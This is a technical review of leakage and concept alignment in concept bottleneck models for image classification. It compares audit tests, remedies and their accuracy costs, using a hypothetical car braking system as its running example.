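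The opposite error can also happen, because a head may not use surplus information. In the same benchmark, the ordinary bottleneck had a CTL above zero, although its head worked with yes-or-no values and could not use the surplus. A simple classifier could recover the shape of the unlisted feet from the concept embedding model's embeddings with 99% accuracy. But the model's own head made little use of this information, because the embeddings encoded unfamiliar feet differently from those in the training pictures.

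In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) adopted CTL as the leakage measure in a broader set of tests and concluded that no single measure is enough. Auditors also need tests that change the concept values and record what the model does.

### Replacing the values

The most direct behavioural test is to set every concept to its true value and see whether accuracy falls, as was done to separate the two 3dshapes models. In an ordinary bottleneck, Parisini and colleagues regard a fall as sure evidence of leakage, because the head evidently relied on information that the true concepts do not contain. Steady accuracy is much weaker evidence that there is no leakage.

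The intervention score can miss a leak, as the braking system shows. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 67% when an operator replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones, but a new head trained on the true values would also reach at most 67%. The intervention score is therefore 0.67 − 0.67 = 0, although CTL is 0.73. The score leaves out any loss caused by an incomplete concept list, so an auditor should also compare accuracy before and after the replacement.

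Even that comparison can fail in embedding models, because alignment leakage can make a correction look effective. Parisini and colleagues found embedding models with severe leakage and an intervention score near zero.

*Measuring What Matters* adds a useful control by intervening with the model's own answers. If a reading is 0.7, the researchers enter "yes", which is what the display already shows. This adds no knowledge, so any change in accuracy must come from discarding the rest of the model's concept representation. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the robots on which the researchers intervened.

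| Design and source of concept labels | Own answers entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, true labels | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, true labels | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ECBM, true labels | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Label-free bottleneck, labels from a vision-language model | −11.3 | −14.7 |

Entering true concept values raises the concept embedding model's accuracy by 18 points, so it would pass a test that used only those values. But entering the model's own yes-or-no answers lowers its accuracy by 16 points, so it had been relying on more than those answers. This control reveals the same problem in ECBM, even though its leakage scores are near zero. Entering true values harms the label-free model, and most of that harm occurs even when the displayed values stay the same.

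A fall in this control can occur without a leak, because turning 0.55 into "yes" also discards uncertainty about the concept. The test cannot distinguish that loss from the loss of leaked information. In either case, the fall shows the auditor that the decision depends on information the yes-or-no display leaves out.

### Shuffling the labels

An auditor can also make the concepts meaningless and check whether the model still works. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) randomly reassigned each training picture's set of concept labels to another picture. The pictures kept their correct class labels, and the concepts still occurred together as often as before, but they no longer described the pictures. Park retrained several designs on the shuffled data. A model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

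One of the datasets was CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 1%. Models with hard concepts, including Park's, scored 1%. A stochastic bottleneck model, which represents dependencies between concepts, scored 5%. LF-CBM, whose concept labels come from a vision-language model, scored 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it reached with the real labels. Its accuracy evidently did not depend on whether the concept labels matched the pictures.

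Park also measured how accuracy changed when the true values replaced all of the models' own concept readings. The hard model's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, while LF-CBM's fell sharply, so the two tests give consistent results.

Shuffling the concept labels and retraining can also catch designs that bypass the concepts. A model with a side channel or a direct route from the image would stay accurate even with meaningless labels, regardless of its leakage score. However, this tests a retrained model, not the one in the car. High accuracy after shuffling shows that the training method can solve the task without meaningful concepts. The model in the car may rely on its concepts more than the retrained one does, because real labels give it something useful to learn.

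### Swapping values and parts

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) left the trained heads unchanged and shuffled the values of each bird concept separately between pictures. Each concept remained as common as before, but the combination given to a head no longer belonged to any one bird. Accuracy fell from 98% to 100% with the correct values to 0.5% with the shuffled ones, which is chance for 200 species. It fell just as far when they assigned the values to the wrong concepts. The heads were therefore using particular combinations of concepts and not, for example, counting how many were present.

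That experiment used true concept labels as input, so it did not test what the encoder adds to its predictions. An auditor can extend it to the whole system by swapping the raw values of two pictures that have the same display. In the braking example, the standing pedestrian (0.60) and the one stepping out (0.95) both appear as "yes". After the swap, the car brakes for the standing pedestrian and drives on for the one stepping out, although both displays still show "yes". If the displayed concepts determined the decision, the swap would have no effect.

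Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also swapped whole components between five models trained separately on the same concepts, connecting the encoder of one to the head of another. The combination should work if "red" means the same thing in both models, but it will make errors if the encoder represents concepts in a way that only its own head can use correctly.

On synthetic pictures with five classes, mismatched encoders and heads scored 100% when λ was 1, 26% when it was 0.1 and 21% when it was 0.01. With their own heads, the encoders stayed at or close to 100% at all three values. Concept accuracy also fell, from 98.5% to 57% and then 52%, so in this experiment an auditor could have found the problem by checking concept accuracy alone.

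On the bird data, with λ at 1, swapping heads lowered accuracy by an average of only half a percentage point (70.7% to 70.2%). This is good evidence against private codes but weaker evidence against leakage in general, because all five encoders started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same pictures. If they all infer "striped chest" from the species' appearance, or encode the same extra detail in the same way, their heads remain interchangeable.

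### An order for the tests

The tests work best if the auditor first checks whether the concept values affect the decision at all and runs the most resource-intensive test last.

1. Trace the path. Hold everything labelled as a concept reading fixed and change the picture. If the output never changes, the auditor can rule out side channels, unnamed parts of embeddings and direct routes from the image. Leakage inside the readings remains possible.

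2. Test the concept list. Train several heads on true concept values for individual pictures, starting with a linear one. If the best head is accurate enough for the application, the list is adequate for the tested conditions. If only the more flexible heads succeed, a linear head is too simple. If none does but the finished model is accurate, the model must be getting information from elsewhere.

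3. Score every concept. Compute CTL and ICL from the numbers that the head receives, repeat the estimates, and score a hard model on the same data to see what zero leakage looks like. Low scores rule out a large surplus in any single reading or pair, within the error of the estimate. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues can then check for leaks spread across several readings, provided that the true concepts leave some uncertainty about the output.

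4. Replace the values. Enter the model's own yes-or-no answers first and the true values second, and compare both results with the original accuracy. If accuracy holds up in both cases, the auditor can rule out a strong overall dependence on the detail behind the display. For an embedding model that failed the first step, improvement with true values is no reassurance.

5. Exchange raw values between pictures with identical displays. Count the outputs that change, and not just the errors, because new mistakes and lucky corrections can cancel out in an average. If no output changes, hidden detail did not decide any of the tested cases.

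6. Retrain on shuffled concept labels. Accuracy near chance rules out a training method that can solve the task with meaningless concepts. This step needs the developer's training data and a full training run, so an outside auditor may have to ask the developer to carry it out under supervision.

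## Can leakage be prevented, and what does it cost?

Developers can stop leakage through soft values by discarding them. If the head of the braking system received only "yes" or "no" for "pedestrian present", it could no longer distinguish a standing pedestrian from one stepping out, and would be wrong in one scene out of three. The leak had made up for a missing concept, so removing it lowers accuracy to what the listed concepts can support. Most other remedies try to avoid that loss.

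### Hard concepts with separate training

A threshold removes the extra detail in each value, but an encoder trained on the task could still pass task information through its errors. Independent training prevents this, because it doesn't reward the encoder for informative errors or teach the head to interpret them. With k concepts, the head receives k yes-or-no values, the same ones the operator sees.

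In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy on the bird photographs and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They trained hard models with the full concept lists and again with most of the concepts removed. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly.

| | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
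|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard concept model | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear head given true concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, hard concepts cost almost nothing. With the short lists, the hard models fell 17 and 24 points behind the ordinary network. (That network uses no concepts, so the difference between its two bird scores must have some other cause.)

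The last row helps explain the losses. For the animals, even perfect readings would give only 76.2% accuracy, so missing concepts account for most of the gap. For the birds, the 22 true values would identify the species 84.9% of the time, which is better than the ordinary network, so most of the loss comes from imperfect readings. With only 22 yes-or-no values to separate 200 species, one wrong reading can easily lead to the wrong species.

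### Predicting concepts in sequence

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the lower accuracy of hard models to missing concepts and to encoders that predict each concept separately. Such an encoder can predict both "fur" and "scales" for the same animal. A soft head can use the probabilities to learn that the two are mutually exclusive, but a hard head receives only the contradictory pair.

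Their encoder predicts the concepts one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

On the bird data, with the full concept list, the share of photographs with all 112 readings correct rose from 68.0% to 81.4%. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, one point below the best leaky joint model, which got every reading right in only 47.9% of photographs. In another test, on hospital records, the models used concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score that warns of a patient's decline. The sequential model reached 48.5%, slightly above the 48.0% of the leaky models.

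The improvement requires more computing. On the bird dataset, each pass through the training data took 83 seconds, compared with 53 for soft models, and the model needed 200 passes instead of 60, so training took about five times as long. Corrections also become more complicated. Park notes that a corrected concept directly updates only later concepts in the sequence, and that updating earlier ones requires sampling.

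Park's own model avoids the fixed order by learning typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. It reached 72.4% on the birds, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard model built on the same network. However, Park's training also adjusts the encoder to improve the final output, so the design does not prevent the encoder from using concept errors as a code. When Park shuffled the concept labels, the model's performance fell to chance, which is evidence against such a code.

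Havasi and colleagues use "hard" slightly differently. Their models draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values according to the encoder's probabilities, rather than applying a threshold, then run the head on each set and average the results. In the braking system, a head trained on true values would give a 50% chance that braking is right whenever a pedestrian is present. Averaging would turn a reading of 0.60 into 30% and a reading of 0.95 into 47.5%. If a developer then tuned the car to brake above 40%, it would again treat the two pedestrians differently, although both display as "yes". A strict threshold on each concept prevents this.

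### Adding a side channel and measuring its use

To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. When they trained with only some of the concepts, the side channel closed the accuracy gap between hard and leaky models. When the side channel is switched off, a small extra network predicts its units from the labelled concepts. The units then add no further information from the input, and accuracy returns to that of a model without a side channel.

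They proposed a completeness score to show when a side channel is needed:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

This is the information the true concepts contain about the output, divided by the information the concepts and the input together contain about it. In the braking example it is 0.252/0.918, or 0.27, so the single concept supplies about a quarter of the information the decision requires.

Marcou and colleagues obtained similar gains in 2026 with 20 unlabelled units. Their model scored 68.2% on the birds with 22 concepts and 91.8% on the animals with nine, performing about as well as the ordinary network or better. But a linear head with perfect readings of those nine concepts would reach only 76.2%. The other 15.6 points must come from unnamed features of the picture or from combinations of the concepts that a linear head cannot compute, and in either case the nine readings don't explain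 those decisions.

An auditor therefore needs to know how often the side channel changes the decision. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposed a test that swaps either the concept values or the side-channel values between images. If the concept list is complete, swapping concept values should greatly reduce the head's accuracy, while swapping side-channel values should reduce it only slightly. If the list is incomplete, some loss from swapping side-channel values is normal, which makes the test harder to interpret.

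Debot and Marra offer a simpler measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). It is the share of inputs for which the model keeps the same answer when its side channel is set to a value that does not depend on the input. In the braking system with a side channel, setting the channel this way makes the car treat both pedestrians alike. That changes one decision in three, so SIS is 67%.

The score also comes with an error margin. The chance that a score measured on n test inputs differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 pictures, this gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. (Debot and Marra state 58% to 62%, which is narrower than their formula allows.)

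They tested five designs on photographs of faces and on a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels because nothing in training discouraged it. The models did so even on the addition task, where the concepts name both digits and so determine the sum, and even with heads flexible enough to do the addition.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. With the penalty, flexible models could add the digits accurately without the side channel. Linear heads cannot compute the sum from the concepts alone, so they were very inaccurate unless they depended on the side channel. In a linear model that classified faces as young or not, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "grey hair".

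The completeness score cannot replace SIS because it can be 1 even for a linear head that relies entirely on one unnamed unit, as long as the true concepts would provide the same information.

A model can also respond well to corrections while still using its side channel. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the side channel from 20 units to 500, correcting the concepts hardly changed task accuracy. When they also penalized wrong answers given after all concepts had been set to their true values, corrections worked about as well with 500 units as with 20. But the side channel still contributed to the output, and the corrected model eventually did better than a linear head given only the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga would count this extra information as benign if it does not interfere with corrections.

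### Penalizing surplus information

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the surplus information from the concept values themselves. They argue that ordinary training makes each value *sufficient* for its concept, meaning it contains all the available information about the concept. Nothing in training makes the value *minimal*, meaning it contains nothing else. For example, a "pedestrian present" value that also distinguishes standing pedestrians from those stepping out is sufficient but not minimal.

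Their minimal concept bottleneck model therefore adds a penalty on

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

which is the information that the value Zⱼ contains about the input X once the true concept Cⱼ is known. It is zero if all pictures with the same true concept value produce the same distribution of Zⱼ.

Computing this quantity directly is impractical, so the researchers use a substitute. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and add a penalty, weighted by γ, on the squared distance between the encoder's value and the target. If the concept is "pedestrian", the penalty pulls the value for every picture with a pedestrian towards +3, whatever the pedestrian is doing. The encoder also adds random noise to each value, which makes small remaining differences hard for the head to use.

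The researchers measured the surplus by leaving some labelled features out of the concept list and training classifiers to recover them from the concept layer. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about an omitted feature the concept values removed beyond what the true concepts would remove, as an average share. It compares an ordinary soft bottleneck with the model under the strongest penalty. MPI3D and 3dshapes are image collections in which every feature of the picture is known, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

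| Dataset | Surplus, ordinary | Surplus, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Accuracy collapsed on the first two datasets because the chosen concepts contain very little information about the answer, not because the method is defective. Sequential hard models also reached only 24% and 30% on them. Nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy on these datasets had come from leakage.

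The penalty was much less effective on photographs, removing about a third of the measured surplus on the birds and almost none on CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images, which are the kind a car's camera produces. Concept accuracy on the birds fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

A low surplus score can also be misleading. Under the weakest penalty, the score on 3dshapes fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but it measured only leakage about floor and wall colour, while the task was to name the object's shape. Task accuracy stayed at 100%, far above the about 30% that the concepts support, so the concept values must still have contained information about shape. Accuracy fell to 32% only under a stronger penalty.

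Developers of a real system would also struggle to choose γ, because they usually have no labels for the features missing from their list. Almudévar and colleagues suggest guiding the choice with other scores, including the Oracle Impurity Score, which tracked their surplus measure fairly well but was less dependable in tests by Parisini and colleagues.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty and keeps its concepts soft. It presents the method as a balance between reducing leakage and keeping useful detail, so an auditor should not expect the method to eliminate leakage.

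### Decision trees that mark the leaks

Some remedies confine leakage to known places instead of trying to remove it everywhere. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) use a decision tree as the head. A tree applies a series of tests to the concepts, and each series ends in a leaf that gives the answer. They build the model in three steps.

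1. They train a tree on the true yes-or-no concept values. Its splits cannot depend on leakage.
2. For each leaf, they try to grow a smaller tree that may also use the encoder's probabilities for the concepts already tested on the way to that leaf. The minimum number of examples per leaf stays the same, so any new split must rely on the extra detail in those probabilities.
3. They attach the smaller trees to the original one and mark them.

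In one example, the listed concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. An operator could accept that answer or stop at the original leaf and treat the two species as indistinguishable. The researchers count the information gained by such a split as leakage, although some of it may legitimately reflect how clearly the feature is present.

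Leakage is often concentrated in a few groups. On a small task with three handwritten digits, the method extended only three of 15 leaves. In the most affected group, accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, and the new split supplied 0.23 bits of information. When the probabilities came from a jointly trained encoder instead, the method extended six leaves, and the split in that group supplied 0.97 bits.

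Confining the leaks limits their benefit. On the birds, with 45 of the 112 concepts, the original tree scored 46.5% and the marked version 47.4%. A tree that could use soft values everywhere reached 55.6%, and an ordinary network 84.4%. In predicting intensive-care patients' survival, the trees differed much less. They scored 81.7%, 82.1% and 83.1%, in the same order, and an ordinary network scored 92.7%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo add that the merged trees may be hard to inspect when the dataset is very large.

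### Why a long concept list can be meaningless

Many recent models take their concepts from a vision-language model, which converts each picture and each concept phrase into an embedding, a list of d numbers. The concept reading measures how well the phrase's embedding matches the picture's. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows that a flat bottleneck of this kind, in which the head can use every concept at once, does not need meaningful phrases if it has enough of them.

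Let z be the embedding and let the rows of a matrix C be the concept vectors, so that the readings are zCᵀ. Suppose that a linear classifier with weights V can separate the classes using z directly. If C contains at least d random vectors, they almost certainly point in enough different directions for some set of head weights W to satisfy CᵀW = V. The head then computes

zCᵀW = zV,

which is exactly what the classifier without concepts would compute. The readings are just another way of writing down the embedding.

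In practice, far fewer concepts may be enough. Wang and Paschke used embeddings of 512 numbers, with random phrases from a dictionary as concepts. With only 64 phrases, the model classified 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against about 95% for a classifier that used the full embedding. With 60 concepts, accuracy was 90.9% for relevant phrases and 89.2% for random ones. The choice of phrases mattered more on the birds, where accuracy was 65.1% with 400 relevant concepts and 52.2% with 400 random ones.

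Concept flow models replace the flat layer with a tree of classes. One node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node has its own short list of concepts, so the model does not use vehicle concepts to tell cats from dogs. In one of the researchers' examples, the flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat.

With random phrases, each node needs enough vectors to solve its own part of the task, so a tree with m nodes needs about m times as many vectors as a flat layer. On CIFAR-10, a four-node tree with 60 relevant concepts scored 91.6%, slightly better than the flat models, while using about seven concepts per class instead of 57. With random phrases, the tree scored 76.5%.

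That is still far above the 10% expected by chance. On a larger set of photographs with 200 classes, random phrases scored 64.9% and relevant ones 70.8%. The tree therefore reduces the accuracy a model can get from meaningless concepts, but much of that accuracy remains. The readings are also still continuous, so each can contain extra detail about the picture.

### Which remedies give a guarantee?

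The accuracy figures come from different networks and datasets, so they indicate the size of each cost and do not rank the methods.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Measured accuracy cost | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, separate training | Surplus detail and error codes | Missing concepts, wrong readings | About none with full lists; 17 and 24 points with short ones | Structural |
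| Hard concepts predicted in sequence | The same, with a strict threshold | Missing concepts | 1 point on birds, compared with the best leaky model | Structural, with a strict threshold |
| Side channel beside hard concepts | Surplus detail in the named values | Decisions based on unnamed units | Little or none | Structural only when switched off |
| Penalty on side-channel use | Some reliance on the channel | The remaining reliance | 0.2 points on one face task; severe for linear heads on digit sums | Lower score |
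| Minimal concept bottleneck | Some of the surplus in each value | Surplus that remains or that the score misses | 2 to 4 points on photographs; up to 75 where concepts say little about the answer | Lower score |
| Tree with marked leaks | Leakage outside marked leaves | Leakage inside them | 8 points on birds, compared with a fully soft tree | Structural for unmarked leaves |
| Concept flow model | Use of concepts from unrelated branches | Surplus detail in soft readings | About none, compared with flat models | Structural for concept use; lower score for leakage |

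Only a model with hard concepts, separately trained parts and no active side channel guarantees that the decision depends only on the displayed yes-or-no answers. A marked tree gives the same guarantee for decisions that end in an unmarked leaf, if its encoder did not learn from the task. For other designs, an auditor has to measure how much unnamed information still affects the output, and measure it again whenever the developer retrains the model.

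## Do the concept readings mean what their names say?

A concept reading can describe the wrong thing even when it is a plain yes or no that carries no extra information. Suppose most pedestrians in the training pictures were on zebra crossings, and the unit called "pedestrian present" learned to detect the crossings instead. The table shows how that unit would perform on an imaginary test set of 1,000 street scenes.

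| Scene | Pictures | Reading | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 450 | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian elsewhere | 50 | no | no |
| Empty crossing | 50 | yes | no |
| Neither | 450 | no | yes |

The pedestrian concept is 90% accurate, but its reading is wrong in every scene that contains a pedestrian or a crossing but not both. Leakage scores would not reveal this, because they measure information about the correct output beyond what the true concept value contains. If that output depends only on whether a pedestrian is present, a crossing detector contains less information about it than the true value does. Hard concepts with separate training don't help either, because they guarantee only that the decision depends on the displayed answers, even if the "pedestrian" answer tracks crossings.

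### How far a model can get on cues

Training rewards an encoder for matching the concept labels, whichever part of the picture it uses. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, work out how well a predictor could do from other concepts alone. Suppose that s other concepts serve as cues and that each cue occurs in at least a share β of the pictures. Whenever a cue occurs, the target concept has a particular value with a probability of at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only the cues can then have an error rate no higher than

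α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term covers pictures in which a cue misleads, and the second covers pictures with no cue at all. With five cues that each occur in half of the pictures and are right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. A "pedestrian" unit could do that well on crossings, traffic lights and shop fronts without ever responding to a person. (The second term holds only if the cues occur independently of each other, so real street scenes, where they cluster, would give a higher figure.)

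### Testing where the evidence lies

Many concepts depend on only part of an image. Raman and colleagues call the smallest part that is enough to determine a concept its local region. For "red fruit", this would be the pixels of the fruit and not those of the bowl. A model respects locality if changes outside the region don't affect the concept's reading. The researchers tested this in three ways.

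The first test searches for the most damaging change. The researchers drew simple pictures with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square chosen independently, so that no shape gave any clue about another. For each concept j, an algorithm looked for the altered picture x′ that maximised

|g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where x′ had to match the original picture x inside the concept's region. All the models had perfect concept and task accuracy. Even so, changes outside the region shifted the readings by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Stopping the training early, penalising large weights and training on altered pictures did not bring the shift below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

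Many of these altered pictures look unlike anything a camera would record, although some needed only small changes. The test therefore shows that irrelevant pixels can control a reading, but not how often they do.

The second test uses only real pictures from the dataset. It compares pictures that share the true value of one concept but differ in others, and records the largest difference in the reading for that concept. This difference fell as the training data became more varied, reaching 0.06 on the drawn shapes and 0.14 on photographs for models trained on half of the available combinations of concepts. This fits the formula above, since varied data makes cues less reliable.

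In the third test, the researchers blacked out part of a photograph. Covering the tail should change the reading for tail colour, but covering the head should not. They used the bird photographs and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for which the concepts were ten kinds of object. The table gives the average change in a reading.

| Model | Birds, own part covered | Birds, other part covered | Everyday scenes, own object covered | Everyday scenes, other object covered |
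|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |

On the birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. In one example, the model kept its reading for tail colour after the tail was covered, apparently because it had inferred the colour from the head and body. The averages are small partly because most birds lack most of the concepts, and covering a part cannot remove a feature that isn't there. The comparison between the columns is therefore more informative than the size of the numbers. Filling the covered area with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

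Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBM, which did better in the first test, with shifts of 0.72 and 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the ordinary seven-layer model. But these models' concept readings hardly changed when the corresponding object was masked, so the smaller shifts are not evidence that the readings depend on that object.

A lack of locality is also a different fault from those that earlier tests measure. The Oracle Impurity Score could not distinguish models with locality from models without it. Adding a side channel, which can reduce leakage, did not improve locality.

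Using context may make a model more accurate on average. People use it too, as when they infer a half-hidden pedestrian from a pair of legs beneath a parked van. But readings based on context are least dependable in unusual scenes, such as a person walking on a motorway, where an operator most needs an independent check. A display that mixed observation and inference without marking which was which would not provide that check.

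### Labels that reward the wrong evidence

The species-level bird labels encourage models to use such cues. When the tail is out of view, an encoder that infers its colour from the species is scored as correct, while one that responds only to visible tails is scored as wrong. Raman and colleagues suggest that hidden parts may explain some of their masking results. Training on more photographs with the same kind of label would only strengthen the reliance on these cues.

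Random label errors do a different kind of damage. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues flipped each yes-or-no label in the bird data with a fixed probability, then trained ordinary concept models on the altered labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
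| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% |

Task accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model predicts the right species. The concept alignment score, introduced with concept embedding models, measures how well the model's internal values for a concept match the true labels. It is calculated by grouping photographs with similar internal values and measuring how far those in each group share the same true label.

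Concept accuracy fell by only 11 points, but the researchers point out that the loss is more serious than it looks, because guessing already does fairly well on yes-or-no questions and small errors in many concepts can add up in the decision. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the models were right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the decision were all in this more vulnerable group.

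A flip rate of 40% can make most "present" labels wrong. If a concept is present in 20 of 100 photographs, 12 of those keep the label "present" after flipping, but 32 of the other 80 gain it, so only about one "present" label in four is correct. The researchers also tested other designs, including concept embedding models and the sequential model of Havasi and colleagues, and all of them clearly lost concept and task accuracy as the noise increased.

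The experiment by Park and colleagues is a stress test, and real labelling errors are rarely random. People confuse similar colours, overlook small objects and disagree about borderline cases. If the training and test labels share the same error, learning it doesn't lower a model's measured accuracy. A developer could therefore measure high accuracy for a concept whose labels are consistently wrong.

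### When a machine supplies the labels

Many recent designs take their concept labels from vision-language models, whose errors can also follow a pattern. Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three of these models with reference labels. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches a picture, Grounding DINO locates things that a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about pictures. The table gives precision, the share of a model's answers that match the reference labels, and then recall, the share of the reference labels that the model recovers. The averages count rare answers as much as common ones.

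| Labelling model | 3dshapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Agreement was worst on 3dshapes, which has the simplest images. The researchers suspect that these computer-drawn scenes are too different from the photographs used to train the labelling models. The high scores on the birds may be inflated, because the prompt for LLaVA included the class name. The model could have answered from general information about the species, which would match the species-level labels even for parts that the photograph does not show.

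Models often did well on the task even when they did poorly on the concepts. On the face photographs, the task was to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other features, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". A model trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.95 on the task and an average AUC of 0.75 on the concepts. The four models trained on machine labels did at least as well on the task (0.95 to 0.99), but their concept AUC was only 0.32 to 0.51. On the birds, LF-CBM scored 0.68 on the task, close to the human-labelled model's 0.69, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with the other model's 0.91.

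Debole and colleagues do not explain why so many of these averages fall below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, so the gap between the human-labelled and machine-labelled models is a safer guide than the absolute values. The one clear exception was a model that used Grounding DINO's labels for the birds. It had a concept AUC of 0.79, though its task score was lower, at 0.60.

In a 2026 analysis of 75 trained models, those with higher concept AUC tended to separate concepts more cleanly (rank correlation 0.86). This qualifies the same researchers' 2025 conclusion that concept accuracy is only weakly related to other measures of quality. Leakage, however, was unrelated to how cleanly the models separated concepts.

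In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme mismatch between names and readings. They gave a model random strings of letters as concepts, and in another run words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law. It still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly on a task with 100 classes, because a linear encoder and a linear head merge into a single classifier, as Wang and Paschke describe.

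Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder to prevent the merger. With random strings as concepts, accuracy then fell by about 25 points to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected by chance. The change therefore makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts but doesn't ensure that the readings are meaningful.

They also propose a check that developers can run before training. A vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits a picture, and the developer converts the 100 highest scores into shares pⱼ that add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

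H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

A low score means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum, 4.61, means that all 100 fit equally well. On the 100-class photographs, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on the birds, where human-annotated attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The check can help a developer reject an unsuitable list, but it relies on a vision-language model's judgement of what fits and cannot show that any single reading is right.

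Automatically generated concept lists need screening. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the concepts that earlier systems used for bird photographs. A photograph can't show a cry, so a unit with that name must respond to something else.

The labelling models in these comparisons are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may well label better. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to name and label concepts extracted from an already trained network, and reports better concept predictions than earlier designs. A developer still needs a sample of careful human labels to check how good the machine's labels are for a particular task.

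### Showing the evidence for a reading

The tests so far examine the model from the outside to look for misplaced evidence. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build the evidence into the model, using a limited set of example images called prototypes. The model works in four steps.

1. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts, such as a face's hair and skin, and blacks out everything else.
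2. The model compares each part with the prototypes and gives most weight to those that match best.
3. The part takes its concepts from the matching prototypes. If the best match is a picture of wavy blond hair, for example, the readings for "blond hair" and "wavy hair" become "yes".
4. The head receives only these yes-or-no readings.

A reviewer can read a table that lists each prototype with its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like the first or looks like the second". Two precautions make the table more trustworthy. The model recomputes each prototype's internal code from its image, so the code cannot contain anything the image lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real image, so reviewers see realistic pictures.

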